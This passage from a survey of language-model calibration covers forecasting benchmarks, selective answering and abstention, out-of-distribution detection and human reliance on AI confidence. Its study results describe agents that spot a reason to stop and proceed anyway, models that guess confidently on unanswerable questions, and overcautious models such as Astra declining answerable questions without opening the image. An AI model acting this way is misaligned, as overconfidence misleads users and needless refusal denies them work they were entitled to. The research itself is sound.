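*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) did make that comparison. About a day before each of the tournament's 104 matches, four assistants searched the web and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss after 90 minutes. The researchers compared these with probabilities derived from betting odds. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so it isn't comparable with the scores above. A forecast that gave each outcome a probability of one third would score 0.667.

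| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.471 | 11.6% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3% | 0.473 | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.483 | 6.8% |
| Grok | 68.3% | 0.471 | 9.7% |
| Betting odds | 68.3% | 0.469 | not reported |

No assistant outperformed the betting odds, though the differences are very small for a sample of 104 matches. Gemini had the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score, so the two measures again disagreed.

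All four assistants were underconfident, whereas the models in the Kalshi test were overconfident. This difference doesn't establish that web search makes models cautious, because favourites in this tournament won more often than the odds implied. Teams that the market gave about a 62% chance won 78% of the time, so any forecaster who followed the odds would have looked underconfident. The assistants followed them closely, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99 for one team's chance of winning. They also all picked the same outcome in 92% of matches, so their calibration results are closer to one independent observation than to four.

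ForecastBench covers many more subjects. It regularly asks models about events whose outcomes are not yet known, taking half of its questions from prediction platforms and generating the other half from databases of information such as share prices. When *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced it, expert forecasters clearly outperformed the best language model. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts), with p-values between 0.14 and 0.41.

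The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises this use of an old human baseline, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts. A newer comparison had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a lead that was not statistically significant. The lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

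Some of this success comes from information supplied with the question. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each question from a prediction platform. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price, and that none clearly beat it after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat it when tested individually, which is reasonable evidence because other people had singled them out beforehand.

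ForecastBench also tested its own baseline models with and without the market price. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. A good score on questions with a market price can therefore be a poor guide to performance on questions without one, which include most of what people ask. The baseline models lacked the search tools of the leading systems, so these results don't show how well those systems would do without a price.

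Forecasting skill may also depend on the form of the question. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers need to learn how its performance declines on other types of question. One example is a conditional question, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. None of these leaderboards reports calibration separately, and it could be worse on such questions even if it is good on the existing ones.

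### Knowing when to search

A search can update an outdated fact or supply the result of a finished event if the model finds a current source and reads it correctly. The model then relies more on the source than on its memory, so its confidence should depend on the source's quality. For an undecided event, the model still has to judge how much the evidence matters. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that the winning systems in its tournaments used an average of 1.7 research sources, compared with 1.0 for the others. Most winners also combined several forecasts and recalibrated the result.

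None of this can help unless the system detects that it needs to search. That is easy when a question mentions a future date. But "Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain?" looks like an ordinary factual question, and a model with an old answer may not check it. A system that searches only when confidence is low would miss many outdated answers, as the filter in the changed-facts experiment did.

A probe trained to detect change could trigger some of the searches that models fail to make, but the evidence for it covers only four kinds of fact and fairly small models. A simpler rule would be to search whenever a question concerns something that often changes, such as who holds an office or what the law says, however confident the model is. This would require more searches and would still miss changes in things nobody had thought to include in the rule.

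## Tests of when to answer and when to abstain

When a system has nowhere to search, or finds nothing useful, it can still decline to answer. In selective answering, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate (the share of its answers that are wrong), but it also lowers the answer rate (the share of questions it answers).

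The best confidence threshold for answering depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Suppose a right answer earns 0.15 points, a wrong one loses 0.85 and an abstention scores zero. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of 0.15 × p − 0.85 × (1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.85. The system should therefore answer only when p is above 85%. This rule works only if the system's confidence is a good estimate of p.

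### How a threshold fails on new data

Suppose a developer wants an error rate of no more than 10% and sets the threshold at 80% confidence. The model gives every answer a confidence of either 90% or 60%. The table shows possible results for 100 questions on the source data and on two sets of target data, with the number of correct answers in brackets.

| Data | Answers at 90% confidence | Answers at 60% confidence | Answer rate | Error rate |
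|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 60 (54 right) | 40 (24 right) | 60% | 10% |
| Harder subject | 50 (30 right) | 50 (20 right) | 50% | 40% |
| Unusual wording | 10 (9 right) | 90 (81 right) | 10% | 10% |

On the harder subject, the threshold is too lax, and 20 of the 50 answers are wrong. On the unusually worded questions, it is too strict. The system withholds 81 right answers, although it could have answered every question and still met the 10% limit. The answer rate barely changes on the harder subject, so the developer could not use it to detect the problem. With labelled target data, the developer could set a new threshold, as in the comparison of languages.

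### Mixing familiar and unfamiliar questions

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran what seems to be the first test of selective answering under distribution shift with a language model. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a reading test in which each answer is a phrase from a Wikipedia passage, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets, which included news articles and trivia. BERT got 81% of the SQuAD questions right and between 18% and 48% of the others, so refusing every unfamiliar question would have withheld many right answers.

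BERT's own probabilities were a poor basis for deciding when to abstain in this mixture. Answers it gave a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% on the unfamiliar questions. Any single threshold near that level was too strict for SQuAD or too lax for the unfamiliar questions. When all the test questions came from one group, the probabilities worked about as well as the researchers' alternative.

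That alternative was a separate error predictor, a random forest (a collection of simple decision trees) that estimated whether each answer was right. Its seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. Kamath and colleagues trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a different unfamiliar dataset than the one used in the test. The table gives averages over all 20 pairings of datasets.

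| Confidence signal | Answer rate at 80% accuracy | Answer rate at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| BERT's probability, with the second dataset added to BERT's own training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Error predictor trained only on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and the second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

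A predictor trained only on SQuAD learns how often answers with a probability of 0.6 are correct on SQuAD. Examples from a second dataset include many errors at the same probability, so the predictor can learn which other features are associated with those errors. Passage length was probably one of these features, since it varies a lot between datasets. Removing passage length reduced the share of questions answered at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%.

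The second dataset helped most when it resembled the test data. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use snippets of web pages, and each helped when the other was the test data. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Most of the overall gain of roughly 8 points came from having an error predictor at all, and the second dataset added only 2.4 points.

These answer rates are also optimistic, because they use the best threshold for the test questions. They are useful for comparing how well each signal ranks answers, but they don't show whether a threshold chosen in advance would have kept accuracy at 80%.

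### Checking answers or retraining the model

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) chose their thresholds in advance. They trained and calibrated several methods for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, then applied them unchanged to NQ-Open. They used the scoring rule above with thresholds of 65% and 85%.

The simplest method, a filter, prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true and converts the result into a probability with Platt scaling. A second method, the learned selector, is the same model fine-tuned on 8,000 examples to recognise right answers. Both methods evaluated the same answers.

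| Dataset and threshold | Filter, answer rate | Filter, error rate | Selector, answer rate | Selector, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 65% | 40.2% | 23.0% | 41% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA, 85% | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| NQ-Open, 65% | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| NQ-Open, 85% | 0.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

Across both thresholds, the selector raised the answer rate on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where the filter let through answers to only two of 2,000 questions. Even after calibration, a weak signal seldom justifies high confidence, so a high threshold blocks nearly every answer.

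On NQ-Open, both methods answered too often. At the 65% threshold, answering scores better than abstaining only if fewer than 35% of the answers are wrong, but 45.7% of the selector's were. Its average score was −0.012, better than the filter's −0.031 but worse than the zero it would have scored by always abstaining.

The selector still ranked answers better than the filter after the change of dataset. Its AUROC was 0.852 on TriviaQA and 0.787 on NQ-Open, compared with 0.779 and 0.648 for the filter. Some of the apparent errors were right answers that automatic grading rejected because they didn't match the reference wording. The researchers found 19 such cases in a review of 75 NQ-Open responses. Correcting them raised the selector's score to −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.006, so the selector may be no worse than always abstaining.

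Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to answer or write "IDK", which made it more cautious. The original model, when told the threshold, answered 79% of TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong. The best of four training variants answered 28% and got 22% of those wrong. But its average score was lower than the simple filter's, and on NQ-Open almost half of its answers were wrong.

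Each training run used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general. The researchers also point out that the reward's penalty for answering can cancel out. The algorithm compares several responses to the same question, and if all of them are answers, they all receive the same penalty.

### An adjustable reward for abstaining

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, had more success with reinforcement learning. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and c for abstaining, so a higher c encourages more caution. Ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward could collapse when a model's initial accuracy was below c. Abstaining then brings a higher average reward than answering, so the model abstains more and more until it has almost no right answers to learn from. With c at 0.4, a 1.7-billion-parameter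 model ended up abstaining on every training problem.

Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises this quantity for each question:

(1 − c) × log(chance of a right answer) + c × log(1 − chance of a wrong answer)

The logarithms make rare successes count for more. Suppose c is 0.4 and a model answers correctly 1% of the time and abstains otherwise. Raising the share of correct answers to 2% adds only 0.006 to its average reward under the ordinary method, but 0.42 to the new quantity. The model therefore still has a strong incentive to try to answer.

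Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with five values of c, each with its own instruction, ranging from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut the share of problems the model got wrong from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share it got right fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

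Those shares are out of all problems, including the ones the model declined. If it answered nearly every problem under the boldest instruction, then under the most cautious one it must have answered about 18% correctly and abstained on about 73%. About a third of the answers it gave under the cautious instruction would then have been wrong.

The researchers also trained a model to play Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game. With c at 0.5, it won 77% of games and hit a mine or made an invalid move in 6%. Without a reward for playing safe, the figures were 67% and 17%.

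### Questions that have no answer

All the questions so far have answers, even if the model can't find them, but some questions have no definite answer as asked. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose of a drug from the milligrams per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight.

Kamath and colleagues found that recognizing when a model is likely to be wrong and recognizing when a question has no answer require different abilities. Training BERT on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, hardly improved its selective answering. Low confidence was also a poor sign that a question had no answer. The error predictor scored 54.0% at identifying unanswerable questions, compared with 48.9% for always giving the most common response. Many of these questions looked just like answerable ones.

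*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some asked about things nobody knows or matters of opinion. Others contained a false premise, left out essential facts, were unclear about what the user wanted, or had answers that might have changed since training. Asking for clarification or explaining the problem counted as abstaining. Another language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

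| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 78% | 66% |
| The same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 75% | 71% |
| The same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

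Model size made almost no difference. Reasoning training raised accuracy slightly but lowered the abstention rate by an average of 24 points. The models often gave definite answers after reasoning that contained expressions of doubt. Part of the drop could come from the test, because the researchers limited the reasoning to about 4,000 tokens and then added the words "Final Answer", which encourage a definite response.

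*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and reasoning versions of models from six families without that forced ending, and the reasoning versions were again worse at abstaining. The reasoning versions needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but kept reasoning after that. Training that penalised reasoning past that point improved abstention by an average of 14.7% and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

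To test questions whose answers change over time, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 versions of the question set FreshQA and treated a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed. Models with higher accuracy tended to abstain less on these questions. Such questions fall between the two kinds because they have an answer, but not one the model could have learned in training.

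Arora and colleagues also tested their mathematics model on AbstentionBench. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declined and the share of its abstentions that were justified. The score rose from 0.472 with a fairly bold instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one. An ordinary assistant model of the same size scored 0.590.

This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. About 45% of the questions in the sample were unanswerable, so abstaining on every question would have scored about 0.62. On the other hand, the scoring counts abstention on an answerable but very hard question as a mistake, even though the model had learned to abstain on such questions.

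### How newer models do

Newer models have improved on answerable questions that may be beyond their knowledge. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The current leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 54, according to Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46 with an accuracy of 68%, which implies that it gets about 22% wrong and abstains on about 10%, so it still guesses on most of the questions it can't answer correctly.

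Models still often fail to abstain when instructions are faulty. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests models on instructions to robots, some of which refer to an object that is ambiguous or missing from the picture. Abstention rates ranged from 9% to 39% across six models. Within the GPT-5.4 family, size had little effect and more reasoning reduced abstention. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests agents on tasks where they should discover a reason to stop. The 15 models abstained in 49% to 79% of these runs, and their most common failure was to identify the reason and proceed anyway.

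Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, with an option to abstain. They then replaced the right option with another wrong one, much as in the legal test with missing holdings. The table covers four of the models. (The accuracy figures follow approximately from the published scores.)

| Model | Answered with the right option present | Accuracy of those answers | Answered with the right option removed |
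|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 37% | 92% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 64% | 70% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94% | 59% | 90% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 99.8% | 58% | 98% |

Wilcox and colleagues call it "false abstention" when a model abstains although the right option is present, but a model should abstain if it can't identify that option. Astra was probably too cautious, though, because it got only about 34% of all the questions right, while the older 5.6 Sol got 58%.

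Removing the right option increased abstention by only 5 points on average across the eight models. Even Astra's rate rose by just 11 points, so it must have chosen a wrong option on many of the questions it would otherwise have got right. Language models wrote and checked the questions, no Arctic scientists reviewed them, and some of the answers may be wrong.

*EarthRecord* (2026) tests both reasons to abstain, using questions about satellite images. On 12 questions without enough evidence, ten models each abstained in at least 30 of 36 runs. But GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 39% of runs on recognition questions, which have answers, and it usually did so without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

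On recognition questions that need a map, GPT-6 Astra answered in 41.5% of runs and was right in 98% of those, while GPT-6 Sol answered in 92% and was right in 78% of those. Under the scoring rule at the start of this section, with its threshold of 85%, Astra would average 0.05 points per question and Sol −0.07. With a threshold of 50%, where a mistake loses as many points as a right answer earns, Sol would score higher, averaging 0.26 points to Astra's 0.20.

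## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system with a single confidence threshold treats 80% confidence the same way for every question. It could instead use out-of-distribution detection to check whether a question resembles the data on which its confidence proved reliable. If the question does, the system uses its confidence unchanged. Otherwise, it can lower the confidence, look up information or abstain.

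The model in the earlier example gives every answer 80% confidence but gets 90% of familiar questions right and 50% of unfamiliar ones. With a perfect detector, a system could report 90% confidence on familiar questions and 50% on unfamiliar ones. If the two groups are equally large and the detector mislabels a fifth of each, accuracy is 82% on the questions it labels familiar and 58% on those it labels unfamiliar, so the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 24.

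Even a perfect detector can only flag a question as unusual. To get the figure of 50%, someone still has to measure how often the model answers such questions correctly. Kamath and colleagues' error predictor learned this from a second dataset.

### How predictable the text is

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a question as well as to each token of its answer. The simplest detector averages the logarithms of the question's token probabilities and flags questions with a low average. But this average measures how predictable the wording is, so a question about an unknown village can score well if it consists almost entirely of common words, while a famous quotation with a typo can score badly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which generative models gave unfamiliar data a higher likelihood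 than familiar data.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, found a similar problem with the perplexity of a model's output, which is low when the model assigns its tokens high probability. They trained a model to summarise BBC news articles and then gave it text from other sources. Perplexity tended to be lower on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail than on BBC articles, so it was worse than chance at detecting the unfamiliar articles, with an AUROC of 0.424. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that is easy to predict but not a good summary.

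### Distance from known data

Ren and colleagues' alternative uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. It works as follows.

1. Run the model on known examples, such as 10,000 BBC articles, and average the hidden states over each text to get one list of numbers, h.
2. Calculate the mean of these lists, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
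3. For a new text, calculate the (squared) Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

D(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

4. Flag the text if the distance is large.

The covariance matrix gives more weight to differences in directions where the known texts vary little. Suppose h has only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 5, and a new text is 3 away from the mean on both. The distance is 3² ÷ 1² + 3² ÷ 5² = 9.36, and 9 of that comes from the first number because it usually stays closer to its mean.

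Some texts are odd in ways unrelated to the task, so they are far from almost any reference set. To cancel this effect, Ren and colleagues subtract D₀(h), the distance from a broad sample of web text. The relative distance, D(h) − D₀(h), is positive when a text fits the general sample better than it fits the known data.

The table gives the AUROC of three scores calculated from the model's summaries. Here AUROC measures how well a score separates unfamiliar documents from BBC articles, not right answers from wrong ones.

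| Unfamiliar documents | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

In a second experiment, on English-to-French translation, relative distance (this time calculated from the input) had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97 on eight of nine unfamiliar datasets. It failed on the ninth, legal text, with an AUROC of 0.389. But legal text shared much of its vocabulary with the training data, and the model translated it well, so a detector that flagged it would have withheld good translations.

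### What distance added to perplexity

Ren and colleagues then tested whether the scores predicted output quality, using human ratings for the summaries and an automatic measure for the translations. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the scores and quality, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. "Familiar" means data from the same source as the training data, and "all" adds the unfamiliar datasets.

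| Score | Summaries, familiar | Summaries, all | Translations, familiar | Translations, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Relative distance | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Sum of the two rankings | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.321 | 0.361 |

(The distance comes from the output for summaries and from the input for translations.)

On BBC articles alone, distance was almost unrelated to summary quality, and adding it to perplexity did not improve predictions of quality. It helped only when the researchers mixed BBC articles with other kinds of text. Distance can distinguish Reddit stories from news articles, and the model wrote worse summaries of Reddit stories. This kind of detector should therefore help a system that receives both familiar and unfamiliar requests, but it may do little to identify errors within one subject.

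### Choosing a reference set for a general model

The summarization model had an obvious reference set, the BBC articles used to train it. For a general assistant, the equivalent would be its pretraining text, which is vast and usually secret. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* that access to this text would not solve the problem, because a model can do badly even on tasks it saw in pretraining.

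They tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). On most datasets, a whole answer's distance from the reference set ranked answers by quality no better than chance. One likely reason is that text generation produces several separate clusters of hidden states, as *Rainproof* (2022) shows, while Mahalanobis distance assumes only one. If half the reference texts are recipes and half are contracts, the mean lies between them, and a text that resembles neither could be closer to that mean than any recipe is.

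Distances worked better when Vazhentsev and colleagues calculated them for each token and used only good answers as the reference set. On two datasets, leaving out the bad answers raised the ranking score by 0.2 to 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With this reference set, the distance measures whether an answer resembles earlier good answers rather than whether the model has seen similar text.

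The best reference set for deciding whether to trust a calibration result is probably the labelled questions that produced it. A question can be common in pretraining text and still be unlike anything in the calibration test. Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence tracked accuracy less closely on questions further from the training questions, which supports this choice.

Even with a good reference set, a detector has to compare the right features. Li, Lu and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was only 0.537, because the network wasn't trained to tell cats from dogs and hadn't learned the features that separate them. For larger classifiers, limiting the distance to the most useful features raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best features for detecting one unfamiliar dataset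 made detection of others worse, and a developer doesn't know in advance which kind of unfamiliar input will arrive. A language model learns far more varied features than a three-class classifier, so missing features should be less of a problem, but choosing which features to compare is still difficult.

### Spread across sampled answers

Answer consistency, described earlier, needs no reference set. Some versions compare the hidden states of the sampled answers instead of their meanings. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such method, EigenScore, which takes a middle-layer hidden state from the last token of each answer and measures their spread.

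A large spread can mean either that the question is unfamiliar or that it is familiar but ambiguous. Spread also misses the confidently repeated errors described earlier. In the tests on Llama by Vazhentsev and colleagues, EigenScore ranked answers worse than the answers' plain probability did on 10 of 16 measures. The sampling methods they timed also added 315% to 700% to the computing time, while their own distance-based methods added 5% to 8%.

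### Features that mark known names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of familiarity inside Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong.

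Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The feature for unknown names responded to the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma model made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it refuse to answer about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown instead of declining.

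In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to refusal are active by default when the model acts as an assistant, and features for known names suppress them. The model declined to say which sport the unknown "Michael Batkin" plays, but answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers strengthened the known-name features for the Batkin question, the model named a sport.

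The same mechanism can cause errors. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he did not write. The known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. Karpathy's name seems to have activated these features even though the model lacked the answer. This explanation is incomplete, because strengthening the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, and most of the effects required unusually strong interventions.

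*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) avoids scores that require access to a model's internal states, because these are unavailable for most commercial models.

### Why familiarity is not correctness

A model can be right or wrong on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, as these examples show.

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
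| Familiar question | "What is the capital of France?" | "Do people use only 10% of their brains?", if it repeats the popular myth |
| Unfamiliar question | "What is 48,317 + 20,552?", which it can work out | "Where was this obscure athlete born?", if it guesses |

A familiar fact can also be out of date, which is what the probe for changed facts tried to detect.

Suppose a model correctly answers 54 of 60 familiar questions and 20 of 40 unfamiliar ones. Refusing every unfamiliar question would prevent 20 of its 26 errors but also withhold 20 right answers. A detector that identified unfamiliar questions perfectly would have an AUROC of 1 for familiarity, but only 0.75 for separating right answers from wrong ones.

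*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity and correctness separately in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The main test used questions about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity was among a layer's neurons at the end of each question, before the model answered. The better of two concentration measures separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98 at every model size. It separated famous athletes from obscure ones about as well, so the separation was not due only to the invented names.

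The largest model gave fully correct answers in all five attempts for 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest did so for none. Among these athletes, the familiarity measures did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones, though 42 athletes are too few to rule out a modest effect.

Brzezinka concludes that sampling answers and measuring the spread of their meanings predicts correctness better than a familiarity signal does, with an AUROC of 0.87 for the largest model. But that figure covers all 126 athletes, not just the famous ones. If every answer about an obscure or invented athlete was wrong, a familiarity signal would also have an AUROC of about 0.87 on all 126, even if it predicted correctness no better than chance among the famous athletes. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that spread predicts correctness better.

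The models also barely used the familiarity signal. Only two of their 2,520 answers about athletes were refusals. Under the same prompts, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 refused in all five attempts for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure ones, but also for 7 of the famous ones. The difference probably comes from how developers trained the models to respond.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that they needed a different feature to predict errors than to recognise names. Among questions that a Gemma chat model answered, this feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about missing information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

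*HACK* (2025) measures knowledge of a particular fact more directly, by asking each question six times. The tested models never gave the expected answer to about 30% of TriviaQA questions and 62% of those in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Researchers can use this method to sort errors in a study, but not to warn users about new questions, because it requires an answer key.

### Whether a detector improves on confidence

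A detector is worth adding only if it reveals errors that the existing confidence signals miss. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tested how much hidden states add to everything observable from outside the model. The baseline combined the text of the question and answer, token probabilities and agreement among samples. The two tasks were recalling identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues and answering multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. The table gives the AUROC for predicting errors.

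| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

Hidden states predicted errors well on their own in the recall task but added almost nothing to the baseline, which already caught nearly every error. They added more on multiple choice, although including Llama's full written response in the baseline reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039. The predictor learned from labelled errors, so a detector that measured only familiarity would probably have added less. But the training and test questions came from the same pools, and a detector should be most useful when they come from different ones.

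Vazhentsev and colleagues did test such a shift, by training their methods on several datasets and applying them to one they had left out. Their best method combined distance with the probability of the answer. On MMLU, it raised the ranking score from 0.405 for probability alone to 0.770. On the other six measures, which covered four datasets, the change ranged from −0.039 to +0.062 and averaged less than 0.01. The MMLU result is also odd, because the same method scored only 0.609 when it was trained on MMLU itself. A second method, which put the distances and the probability into a single regression, scored 0.122 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.277 for probability alone.

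Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs may be more useful when researchers adapt them to detect errors directly. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat each choice of the next token as a classification, which lets them apply methods developed for image classifiers. They report strong results on reasoning tasks from a single answer and without any training, although a detector can find faulty reasoning without recognising that a subject is new.

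## Trusting AI systems in situations where they have not been tested

A detector can flag an unfamiliar question, but it can't measure how often the model answers such questions correctly, so someone who needs an answer still has to decide how much to trust the model's confidence.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes speech recognition systems that were trained on clean recordings and did badly on noisy speech, but were often highly confident in their mistakes. It warns that a medical system could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody sends the case for human review. Safety checks that depend on trained models could also fail without any sign of error. Developers usually have plenty of labelled data for training, but little or none from the setting where people will use the system.

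The argument for concern has three premises:

1. People rely most on a model's confidence when they can't check its answers.
2. Testers can measure calibration only on questions whose answers someone can check.
3. Good calibration on those questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on others.

If all three are true, people have the least evidence that a model's confidence is reliable in the situations where they most want to use it. The model could still be well calibrated on questions nobody can check, but nobody would have good reason to believe that it is.

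### Whether people rely more when they can't check

People rely on AI more when they are less confident in themselves. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own answer before seeing the AI's. They adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36% when it was highest. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people with less confidence in themselves asked for advice more often and followed it more closely. Using the AI also made them more confident in their own responses. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), people without expertise rely on AI more as tasks become more complex.

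Experts often do the opposite. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites evidence that experienced radiologists tend to ignore correct advice that contradicts their first diagnosis. The first premise is therefore more accurate for novices, though the main influence seems to be people's perception of their own expertise. An expert who moves into a neighbouring field may overestimate their ability to check the answers.

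It is also unclear how much people's reliance on a model depends on the confidence it expresses. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They first had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer 7,494 MMLU questions in each of five languages and include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt in every answer. Human raters classified GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on their ratings did the same for Llama's. Overall, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 49% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

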